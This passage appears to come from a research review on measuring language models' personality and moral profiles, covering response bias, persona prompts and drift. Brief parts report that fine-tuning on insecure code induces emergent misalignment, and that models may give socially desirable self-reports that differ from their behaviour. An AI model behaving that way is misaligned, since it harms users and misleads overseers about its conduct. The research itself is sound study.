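Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the answers varied because the items describe human lives. They rewrote the items for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects," for example. The answers varied about as much as before. This counts against the idea that better-suited wording alone would steady the scores, although the researchers had not validated the new items.

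Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, made the answers more variable. The two GPT-OSS models varied more at each higher level of reasoning effort, and the Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning than without it. The researchers ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0, so some of the variation came from sampling.

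At the same time, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen models became more confident in their individual answers, probably because each run produces a different line of reasoning and the rating follows from it. For an item about finding fault with others, the reasoning in one run might focus on the model's job of correcting mistakes and lead to a confident 4, while in another it might focus on the model's politeness and lead to an equally confident 2. A high probability on one digit in a single run would therefore be of little help in predicting the next run's rating.

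Tosato and colleagues show that a score from one ordering and one wording of a questionnaire has an error that a researcher can't detect without trying others. They also conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behavior. That goes further than their results, which, as they acknowledge, cover answers to personality questionnaires and not conduct.

### Five runs of the same prompt

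Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. One was the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. Each model answered all of them five times in English and five times in Chinese, and its answers were highly repeatable in both languages. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were among the steadiest, while Kimi K2 was less steady.

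For one of their main measures of repeatability, they calculated, for each model separately, how well its ratings on different items lined up from run to run. A model scores well if it consistently rates cruelty as highly relevant to right and wrong and math skill as irrelevant. Nearly any competent model would do that, so the measure cannot show that two models differ from each other.

Their other analyses do address differences between models. Two runs of the same model were much more alike than runs of different models. The researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on four runs from each model and used them to identify which model produced each profile in the fifth run. Using the ratings alone, the classifiers were right 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the classifiers were trained on English answers and tested on Chinese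 ones, the best result was 78%.

The two studies do not contradict each other, since they varied different things.

| | Tosato and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Two on personality | Seven, including one on moral foundations |
| Main change between runs | Order or wording of the items | Only the random draw of each answer |
| Earlier answers in the prompt | Yes, in most tests | No |
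| Temperature | 0, or 0.6 for the reasoning tests | Each provider's default |
| Repetitions | 250 in most tests | 5 in each language |
| Main comparison | Spread of answers to one question | Runs of one model against runs of other models |

Shao and colleagues sent every item in a separate request and kept the wording fixed, which removed the two sources of variation that PERSIST was built to measure. They found that answers were steady when the same prompt was resampled. Costa and colleagues' moral robustness score, explained in the next section, also measures this kind of steadiness. A model can answer one wording the same way nearly every time and still answer a paraphrase differently.

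They did try one change of wording. Their first set of instructions began "You are now completing the" followed by the questionnaire's name, and the second began "Please complete the following." The rest of the instructions differed about as little. Of the seven questionnaires, scores shifted most on the one about moral foundations. However, they ran the first version in April 2026 and the second in June, so updates to the models could have caused part of the shift.

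Missing answers also complicate comparisons between models. The instructions allowed a model to reply "N/A" when an item had no meaningful equivalent for an AI. The software then repeated the request up to four more times and kept the first usable rating. Even so, 13% of all items had no usable rating, ranging from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. The share was 27% for loyalty items. The researchers averaged the remaining ratings, so two models' loyalty scores may come from different items.

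### Telling a trait from a response bias

Repeatable answers have a systematic cause, but that cause could be a trait or a response bias. Psychologists include reverse-keyed items to separate the two. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism because agreement raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement lowers it. An anxious person should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees regardless of content will agree with both.

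In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this idea to 56 post-trained models. Ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and the other 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model took a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The researchers compared the results with answers from 20,993 people.

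They write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait level. The keying sign $k_j$ is $+1$ for forward-keyed items and $-1$ for reverse-keyed items. The bias $b_i$ is positive for respondents who lean towards high numbers and negative for those who lean towards low ones, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise that averages out over many items. Because $k_j$ multiplies the trait but not the bias, switching to a reverse-keyed item flips the effect of the trait but does not change the effect of the bias.

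Averaged over many items, the equation gives

$$\text{forward mean} = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \text{reverse mean} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

Half the difference between the two means gives the distance of the trait from the midpoint, and half their sum gives the midpoint plus the bias:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \frac{\text{forward} - \text{reverse}}{2}, \qquad \hat b_i = \frac{\text{forward} + \text{reverse}}{2} - m$$

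In an invented example, a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. Its average rating is 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is $3 + (4.2 - 3.8)/2 = 3.2$, just above the midpoint. Its estimated bias is $(4.2 + 3.8)/2 - 3 = 1.0$, so its ratings are a full point too high on both kinds of item. A researcher who used only one kind could not detect this bias. The forward-keyed items alone would give a high score of 4.2, and the reverse-keyed items alone would give a low score of $6 - 3.8 = 2.2$ after reversing the scale.

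#### What the correlation between the two means shows

The same logic works for a whole group of respondents. Suppose they differ mainly in the trait. Those with high forward means will then have low reverse means, and the two will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, a respondent who leans high will have high means on both kinds of item, and the correlation will be positive. As long as trait and bias are independent of each other, the covariance (which has the same sign as the correlation) is

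$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{forward}, \text{reverse}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias across respondents and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait. The sign shows which variance is larger. With many items, the noise is negligible and both means have a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$. Dividing the covariance by this sum gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

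$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was $-0.82$ among people and $+0.68$ among models. Bias therefore accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, Meyer and colleagues estimate its share at 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every item, which is an extreme form of bias. Without them, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which by the same formula still puts the share of bias at about 78% to 87%. Trouble with words like "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items, doesn't seem to explain the result, because leaving out the reverse-keyed items with a negation hardly changed the correlations.

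### Why a recognizable profile may still be bias

A difference in bias alone can look like a difference in character. For example, three hypothetical models that all have a trait level of 3.2 on the same 5-point scale can score differently if their biases differ.

| Model | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Score from forward items only | Score from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
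| B | 0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| C | −0.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

If the three models answer at a temperature of 0, the same prompt will give the same scores next week. On a test with only forward-keyed items, A will always score higher than B, and B higher than C, so a classifier could tell them apart without error. By the usual standards, the test is perfectly reliable and the profiles are distinct, even though the models do not differ in the trait the test is meant to measure.

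Real models' biases seem steady enough for this to happen. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps its direction and size across the parts of one questionnaire, though less so between questionnaires and other kinds of task. Shao and colleagues' classifiers identified the right model 67% to 78% of the time using only the pattern of missing answers, which contains no ratings of moral concerns. Their results do not rule out real differences in traits, since the classifiers that used ratings could draw on the content of the answers as well as on response habits. But identifying the right model does not by itself show which of the two they used.

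The usual check on whether a questionnaire's items belong together can fail for the same reason. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items $n$ and their average correlation $\bar r$ with one another:

$$\alpha = \frac{n\,\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

Psychologists usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. To see how bias affects alpha, Meyer and colleagues calculated the average correlation for 29 scales and tasks, made up of the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. For the models, the average correlation was 0.61 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On evenly balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative. The larger a scale's share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers appeared, with a correlation of $-0.95$. For people,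 that correlation was only $-0.41$, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced scales.

Choice tasks have the same problem as questionnaires. In some of the 24 risk measures, the respondent picks between two gambles. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. To prevent this, the researcher has to put the riskier gamble under A in half of the problems, which serves the same purpose as reverse-keying. When the tasks were balanced this way, the models' apparent consistency vanished there too.

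#### Claims about inner experience

Models also differ in how readily they describe themselves as having experiences. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns across all 45. A single dimension accounted for 47% of the variation, although the questionnaires are supposed to measure many different things. Models from the same company could score very differently on it, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro did.

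Models at one end of this dimension were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations. Items that people rated as describing an inner life were more closely tied to that end, and items rated as socially desirable were tied to the other. These two ratings and four others explained only 22% of the differences between items, so this interpretation is partial. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human. The items where this most reduced disagreement between models were largely the ones that had revealed the shared dimension.

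A model's willingness to claim experiences can look like a response bias in the equation above. A model that denies having feelings would disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool," so the formula would assign it a negative bias. This habit might be more meaningful than a preference for low numbers, because it reflects how the model describes itself, but it would still be weak evidence of how calmly the model handles an angry customer.

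### How far the result reaches

Meyer and colleagues used measures of personality and risk-taking, not morality. The models' average bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality traits (0.30), so the size of the bias depends on the subject. Estimating the bias for moral questionnaires would require a balanced moral questionnaire.

The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, averaging 0.23 against 0.48, while the average human profile scored 0.09. The proprietary models matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had about twice as much bias on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the relation was too weak to rule out chance. The figure of 81% to 90% comes from a group made up mostly of open models and may well be too high for the leading commercial ones, but ten proprietary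 models are too few for a separate estimate.

The figure is also a ratio, so it depends on how much the models differ in the trait. If post-training gave every model nearly the same level of agreeableness, the trait could explain very little of the variation in their scores. Suppose the models' trait levels had a standard deviation of 0.1 and their biases one of 0.2. Bias would then account for 80% of the variance, even though it moved a typical score by only a fifth of a point. A large share of bias therefore weakens claims that one model is more agreeable than another, but it has much less bearing on whether models in general are agreeable. In PERSIST, larger models had more prosocial average scores even though the study's Big Five questionnaire contains reverse-keyed items, which is a reason to keep the two claims separate.

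The direction of the bias does not point to an obvious cause. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, as the two Llama 2 models had done in 2023. If models were simply trying to please the questioner, nearly all of them would probably lean towards agreement. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable dispositions or have ones that human questionnaires fail to measure. They ran every test at a temperature of 0 and treated each model as a single respondent with no persona, so their results do not cover models prompted to play a character.

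### A moral questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items

None of the 30 scored items on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is reverse-keyed, so a higher rating always means a higher score, whether the item is about the relevance of cruelty or a soldier's duty to obey.

A researcher who gives a model only this questionnaire therefore gets the forward mean, $\theta + b$, and cannot separate its two parts without a reverse mean. The gap between DeepSeek V3's and GPT-4.1's authority scores in Costa and colleagues' study could come from a difference in the weight the two models give to authority, a difference in bias, or both. Running the questionnaire again would not separate these, because a stable bias would recur along with the trait. A high Cronbach's alpha would not separate them either. Six items with the average correlation of 0.61 that Meyer and colleagues found on scales with few or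 no reverse-keyed items would give an alpha of 0.90.

Comparisons between foundations within one model are safer. If a model's bias is the same for every item, it cancels out when one subtracts the authority score from the care score:

$$(\theta_{\text{care}} + b) - (\theta_{\text{authority}} + b) = \theta_{\text{care}} - \theta_{\text{authority}}$$

Without a persona, the models in Costa and colleagues' study scored much higher on care than on authority, and a uniform habit of choosing high numbers could not have produced that difference. Such a habit could have made the difference smaller, since ratings cannot go above 5. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model puts care before authority than of which of two models is more deferential.

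The two unscored items are a rough check on whether a respondent pays attention to content. An attentive respondent should give a low relevance rating to whether someone was good at math and a high agreement rating to "It is better to do good than to do bad." A model that gives 3 to both may be answering without regard to the content, and one that rates math at 4 may be biased towards high numbers. Two items are too few to estimate a bias, but studies could report these ratings without extra work.

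A proper solution would require new items or a new format. For the agreement items, a researcher could write opposites, such as "Children should learn to question people in authority." Opposites are harder to write for the relevance items, because a rating of 0 means that a consideration does not matter, not that the respondent holds the opposite value. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, reversing the answer scale on half of the items, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree." Reversing it on all the items did not solve the problem in their experiments.

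Even a balanced questionnaire would not remove the effect of socially desirable answers from the trait score. A model that has learned to give the approved answer will agree that compassion is a crucial virtue and disagree that suffering is none of its concern. Its mean scores on forward and reverse items will move in opposite directions, as they would for a respondent who cares about suffering. Distinguishing the model from that respondent requires evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't being asked about its values.

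## What persona prompts change

Unlike rewording a questionnaire, a persona prompt changes who the model answers as, and it shifts moral scores much more than repeating the same question does. That alone does not show that a model lacks a default profile, because people also answer differently when asked to answer as somebody else.

### Resampling compared with a new character

Costa and colleagues measured both effects in the study that produced the traditionalist's scores. They took 100 short character descriptions from a published collection. Most give a job, an interest or a place, such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora," and few state a moral view. Each of the 15 models answered all 30 scored items ten times as each character, at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

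For a character $p$ and an item $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of the ten ratings and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Moral robustness is one divided by the average of these standard deviations:

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{100 \times 30}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Moral susceptibility uses the averages instead. For each item, $\tau_q$ is the standard deviation of the 100 characters' averages, and susceptibility is the mean of $\tau_q$ over the items:

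$$S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q$$

Suppose a model rates an item about authority ten times as the tour guide and ten times as a statistician. As the tour guide it gives nine 3s and one 4, and as the statistician it gives all 1s. The single 4 slightly lowers its robustness, while the gap between the two averages, 3.1 and 1.0, raises its susceptibility.

Robustness, or how steadily a model plays one character, ranged from about 3.3 to 108. Susceptibility, or how far a model moves between characters, ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04. The correlation between them across the 15 models was −0.03, so a model's robustness doesn't predict its susceptibility.

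Robustness is a reciprocal, so differences between models look larger than they are in rating points. Converting it back to $\bar\sigma$ puts both effects on the questionnaire's 0-to-5 scale.

| Model | Robustness | Spread from resampling (points) | Spread between characters (points) | Ratio of the two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.036 | 0.81 | 22 |
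| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.069 | 0.82 | 12 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.218 | 0.67 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 | 2 |

When one rating in a set of ten differs from the rest by a single point, the set's standard deviation is 0.32. DeepSeek V3's spread is about what one such rating in nearly every set would produce, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about what one such rating in 3% of sets would produce. Both models are fairly steady by this standard, and changing the character moves their ratings much further. The average susceptibility of the 15 models is 0.78, which means that two characters picked at random typically differ by about one point on an item. Some pairs differ by far more. On loyalty, the models averaged 4.74 as a hardcore fan of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, 1.63 as a skeptical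 statistician, and 2.53 without a persona.

Costa and colleagues name two different models as the least susceptible, Llama 4 Scout in one place and GPT-4o Mini in another. Their table lists 0.667 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.663 for GPT-4o Mini, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04, so they are effectively tied. The models' results also don't all cover the same characters, because the researchers dropped a character from a model's results if at least one item had no usable rating.

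The thirtyfold range in robustness is largely due to the low temperature. A model computes a number for each possible rating, then converts those numbers into probabilities. Suppose two models choose only between 3 and 4, and the number for 3 is higher by 0.5 in the first model and by 0.1 in the second. At a temperature of 1, their ratings have nearly the same standard deviation, 0.48 and 0.50. At 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.44, so the first model appears more than five times as robust. When Costa and colleagues varied the temperature for five OpenAI models, the gaps in robustness also grew as the temperature fell, although the models stayed in the same order. Susceptibility changed much less. A robustness score is therefore more useful for ranking models than for judging how steady a product will be at its usual settings.

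Persona prompts differ in wording as well as in persona, and rewording alone can change a model's score. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) separated the two effects by giving seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant." The models answered questions from five datasets, some about facts and some about beliefs and values. For every model and dataset, the answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. The content of a persona therefore affects answers more than rewording alone does, though Costa and colleagues' susceptibility scores may still include some of both effects.

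### Which stage of training matters

The company that made a model accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both Claude models are among the most robust, and the DeepSeek, Grok and Llama models are among the least. Larger models were not systematically more robust than smaller ones from the same company. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training mainly determines robustness. Susceptibility varies little between models and has no statistically significant link to the company, so they attribute it mainly to pre-training, in which all the models learn from similar text.

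The company pattern alone does not show which stage of training produces it, because models from one company often share pre-training data, network design and the software that runs them, as well as post-training methods. The company accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, while sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% on average. This result was not statistically significant and could be chance, but with so few models a real effect could easily go undetected.

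A simpler explanation could also account for the narrow range of susceptibility. All the models received the same descriptions, and any model that understands them will rate authority higher as a traditionalist than as a skeptical statistician. The researchers' choice of characters may therefore determine much of the score. This is compatible with the pre-training explanation, since models probably learn what traditionalists are like from pre-training text. But it means we should expect similar scores from any group of competent models, regardless of their later training.

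A more direct test is to train a model further and measure it again. Costa and Vicente (2026) did this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, using the same 100 characters and questionnaire. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Training on insecure code is known to cause harmful behavior on unrelated subjects.

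Robustness fell by 60% on average after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code. This supports the claim that later training affects robustness, and shows that even harmless training can make a model much less steady. Training on insecure code also raised susceptibility by 37% to 112%. In the earlier comparison of 15 models, the most susceptible model scored only 57% higher than the least susceptible. A small amount of harmful training can therefore change susceptibility by more than the gap between the most and least susceptible commercial models, so pre-training does not permanently set it.

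Harmless training seems to affect susceptibility less. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on good medical advice, susceptibility fell by 2% in one and 13% in the other, while robustness fell by 26% in both. GPT-4o's susceptibility on a Big Five questionnaire rose by only 1% after training on secure code. So robustness may well be easier to change than susceptibility. However, these experiments used small, narrow datasets, and a company's full post-training is much larger and more varied.

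The copies trained on insecure code also show why a high susceptibility score isn't proof of good role-play. The original GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Characters who had differed by a point or two could now end up at opposite ends of the scale, which increases susceptibility even if the model portrays each of them more crudely. Poor instruction-following doesn't explain the change, because all three versions of GPT-4o gave 300 correct answers out of 300 when they had to look up a number in a table and answer in the same format.

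### A stable average over different characters

Lee and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models have "inertia," meaning that their values stay largely the same whatever character they play. They generated three sets of 200 characters, choosing traits such as age, income, religion, occupation and country at random. Each of their seven models had nearly the same average scores in all three sets, with correlations of about 0.99. They conclude that the pattern comes from the model and not from the particular characters.

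But two random samples of 200 voters would give similar averages in a poll even if the voters disagreed strongly with one another, and the same is true of large random sets of characters. If the characters' ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.9, roughly the figure for loyalty items in Costa and colleagues' study, the average of 200 characters has a standard error of $0.9/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.06. The averages of two sets will then typically differ by about 0.09. Average scores on different foundations can be more than a point apart, so the two sets' average scores will correlate almost perfectly.

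Both findings can be true. The average over many characters stays the same because the method for creating them does, while any one character may be far from that average. A method that produced 200 traditionalists would probably give a different average. The average is useful for learning how a model portrays a broad population, but it is a poor guide to what the model will answer as one particular character.

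Lee and colleagues' better evidence for inertia comes from comparing the models' answers with and without a persona. Models ranked the values in almost the same order whether or not they were playing random characters, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. A model's default ranking may therefore influence how it plays other people. However, the rankings could also match because the model is portraying people accurately, and those people rank the values in a similar order themselves. People in most cultures tend to put caring for those close to them near the top and power over others near the bottom. Rozen and colleagues found that models' rankings under many kinds of persona prompt correlated with the usual human ranking at above 0.8.

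The inertia also varies from one value to another. In three models for which Lee and colleagues had the necessary data, a character's religion had a large effect on the value Schwartz calls tradition, with average scores of 2.48 for non-religious characters and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion had a small effect on universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and a character's sex had almost no effect on any value. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of religion may partly reflect stereotypes.

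Costa and colleagues' results have a similar pattern. Averaged over their 15 models, susceptibility is 0.98 for purity, 0.89 for loyalty and 0.86 for authority, but only 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness. Post-training may have made care and fairness harder to change, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but there are more mundane explanations. The default averages for care and fairness are above 4 on a scale that ends at 5, so there is little room for a character to score higher. A random set of facts about a person also gives a model no particular reason to lower these scores, since a clerk from Romania and a farm manager from Uruguay will probably both condemn cruelty. Care scores can fall a long way when a description suggests a cooler attitude. Playing the skeptical statistician lowered the models' average care score from 4.11 to 2.91, although his description only mentions that he is cautious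 about misreading a type of data analysis.

### Whether a character stays the same

If a model can hold an assigned character, a character who values tradition more than another should still do so after an unrelated conversation. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues tested this in *Stick to your Role!* (2024) with 21 models, including GPT-3.5 and models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction and 50 real people. It first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself acting as the user, on one of the five topics from Kovač's 2023 study of ChatGPT, such as grammar or chess. It then answered a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, with each item asked separately after that same conversation.

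The researchers ranked the characters on each value after each conversation and calculated how well the rankings agreed between topics. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, reached an average correlation of 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people, and most of the others did much worse. Studies that followed people over time found correlations of 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. The models therefore did worse on what should have been an easier test, since a short chat about grammar should change a person's values much less than eight years of early adulthood. Random sampling may explain some of the gap, though people's answers are noisy too.

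Longer conversations made the problem worse. For Mixtral playing the Tolkien characters, the correlation fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43. Yet each character's own ranking of the ten values remained about as stable as before. Both results could occur if the characters became more alike, and further analysis by Kovač and colleagues confirmed that they drifted towards a similar profile. A hero and a villain, for example, might both end up with the same ranking, which would stay stable from one topic to the next, while the differences between them became too small to keep them in order. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training models to act as assistants causes the drift. They tested the effect of length on characters in only one model, and all the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

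Persona prompts can also affect how coherent a character's answers are within one conversation. For each type of prompt in their 57-item test, Rozen and colleagues mapped the 19 Schwartz values, placing two values close together if high scores on one tended to go with high scores on the other. They then measured each map's distance from one based on 53,472 people, where 0 is a perfect match. The plain prompt gave distances from 0.42 to 0.92. Prompts that told the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws," lowered this to 0.10 to 0.23. Prompts with only a name, or with an age, job and hobby, gave distances from 0.12 to 0.75.

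Stating one value in the prompt was enough because the models adjusted the others to fit. The stated value received the highest score, and in five of the six models the scores fell steadily with distance around Schwartz's circle. For example, a character devoted to rules would also score fairly high on a neighboring value such as tradition and low on an opposite one such as independence. This shows that the models have learned which values go together in people and can use that pattern to fill in a character, which fits both the simulator view and the persona selection view. Each run was a single session, so the results do not show that any character would keep these values in a later conversation.

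When the prompt stated no value, the default character could look quite strange. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first of the 19 values, while people on average rank it 16th. It ranked caring for people close to it 18th, while people on average rank that first. In moral foundations questionnaires, by contrast, models usually score high on care. Perhaps a chat model's default character has no close friends or family to care for. If so, the low rank is weak evidence about how much the model weighs other people's welfare.

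#### When self-reports and expression come apart

A character's questionnaire answers can stay the same while the way it talks changes. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, characters with few, moderate or many symptoms of ADHD, an attention disorder. The study did not test morality, but unlike the studies of values, it paired self-reports with ratings of the characters' writing. Each model completed a self-report questionnaire as the character. The three models named above also scored every character's symptoms from its writing, including text they had written themselves, without seeing the persona instructions. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

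The conversations lasted 18 turns, with a partner who asked simple, neutral questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of characters with many symptoms rose by 0.2 points on average, while the raters' scores for the same characters fell by 3.5. For moderate characters, the self-reports did not change and the raters' scores fell by 2.4. The raters' scores for characters with many symptoms fell most in GPT-5.1, by 5.5 points, and least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 1.6.

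A likely reason is that the persona instructions stay in the prompt. They list symptoms, and the questionnaire asks about symptoms, so a model can answer correctly from the list no matter how the character has been talking. Nothing in the conversation reminds the model of the symptoms in this way. The neutral questions may also have given the characters fewer chances to show symptoms as time went on, so part of the decline may not be due to the persona fading. The model raters agreed less towards the end, which makes the size of the decline less certain. However, in a separate check on 20 short texts about a working day, their scores closely matched those of five psychologists.

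In the same study, models without a persona wrote about a working day and then completed the questionnaire. They reported a moderate number of symptoms (an average score of 14.7), but raters found almost none in their texts (2.2). A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have described the models' default character quite wrongly.

### What a shift between personas can prove

Suppose a nurse completes the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* as herself, then again as her very traditional grandfather would, and her authority score rises by two points. She understood the instruction and knows her grandfather well, so nobody would conclude that she has no moral profile of her own. Similarly, when a model scores 4.58 on authority as a traditionalist, this shows that it can follow an instruction to answer as someone else, which role-play requires, but not that it lacks a stable default.

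Shifts that nobody asked for are stronger evidence against a default profile. The nurse's answers should not change much because she has just been talking about chess. If a model's default scores change after such a conversation, a persona instruction cannot explain the change. Kovač and colleagues found that characters also drifted unprompted in long conversations, but this mainly shows that models fail to maintain assigned characters. They also found that several models without a persona kept their ranking of values fairly stable across topics, with correlations as high as 0.84.

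A supporter of the simulator view would say that the comparison with the nurse assumes the point in dispute. The nurse had values before the hospital gave her the questionnaire, and they affect what she does when she isn't playing a role. On this view, a model has no such person behind its characters. The default Assistant is one more persona, so playing the traditionalist is no more a pretense than playing the Assistant.

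The model goes back to its default character when the persona prompt is removed, but restoring the prompt brings back the traditionalist just as reliably. Each prompt brings back its own character, so neither return shows that one character underlies the other.

The persona selection view accepts most of this argument but holds that the Assistant character has a moral profile. If a model plays the Assistant in most of its work, that profile could be worth measuring even if the underlying model has no profile of its own.

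An observation that could separate a default profile of the model from one more persona is whether the default leaves a trace in the other characters. Let $D_{m0}$ be the amount by which model $m$ scores care above authority without a persona, and let $D_{mp}$ be the same difference when it plays character $p$. Using a difference cancels any uniform response bias. A simple equation for the trace is

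$$D_{mp} = c_p + \lambda D_{m0} + e_{mp}$$

where $c_p$ is what the character contributes in any model, $e_{mp}$ is everything else, and $\lambda$ is the share of the model's default that carries over. If the default is just one more persona, $\lambda$ should be close to 0. If it reflects a lasting disposition of the model, $\lambda$ should be clearly positive.

In Costa and colleagues' results without a persona, GPT-4.1 scored care 2.65 points above authority and DeepSeek V3 scored it 1.37 points above, a gap of 1.28 between the models. If $\lambda$ is 1, the same gap should appear on average when both models play the tour guide or a Deaf teenager. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the gap should be 0.64, and if $\lambda$ is 0, there should be no consistent gap. The test would work best with characters who score near the middle of the scale. The traditionalist's authority ratings, for example, are so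 close to 5 that the models have little room to differ. Costa and colleagues published the ratings for every model, character and item, so someone could estimate $\lambda$ without querying the models again. But noise in the default scores would make the estimate too low, and having only 15 models would make it imprecise.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model still affects moral scores when models play characters. They subtracted each model's average rating from its scores, which also removes any uniform tendency to rate high or low. On this measure, Claude 3 Opus scored authority between 0.03 and 0.10 below its own average while playing random characters, and Llama 3 70B scored it between 0.55 and 0.59 below. The difference appeared in every persona set with results for both models. The two models therefore portrayed similar populations differently, but this could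 be because they have different beliefs about those populations, not because their own defaults differ.

Drift in long conversations can also test whether models tend to return to their default profiles. They do if fading characters move towards the default of whichever model is playing them, rather than all moving towards the middle of the scale or the user's tone. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' conversations, the raters' scores fell for characters with many symptoms and rose slightly for those with few, which could be a move towards the default. But the default character's score also rose slightly, and a general drift towards moderate behavior could explain the changes in the other characters too.

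A clearly positive $\lambda$ would count against the claim that the default is just another persona. It would not decide between the trait view and a version of persona selection in which the Assistant's preferences carry over to other characters, because both predict a positive $\lambda$. A company that plans to run a model under a persona could still use the published default scores to help it choose between models if $\lambda$ is high, but would have to test each model in its intended role if $\lambda$ is near 0.

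## Whether a model's choices fit one ranking across tasks

In most real work, a prompt gives a model a task, such as writing a news article, without assigning it a character. If the model has priorities of its own, its choices should reflect them across tasks. Several teams have looked for such priorities by making models choose between two outcomes, or between two wrongs, and checking whether a single ranking could have produced all the choices. Forced choices avoid the tendency to pick high or low numbers that distorts ratings, although a model can still favor an option because of its position or label.

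### Fitting a value to every outcome

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the strongest claim that a model has a single value system. They put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 chat models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and ran most prompts ten times at a temperature of 1. The result for each pair was the percentage of answers that favored one outcome, such as 76%.

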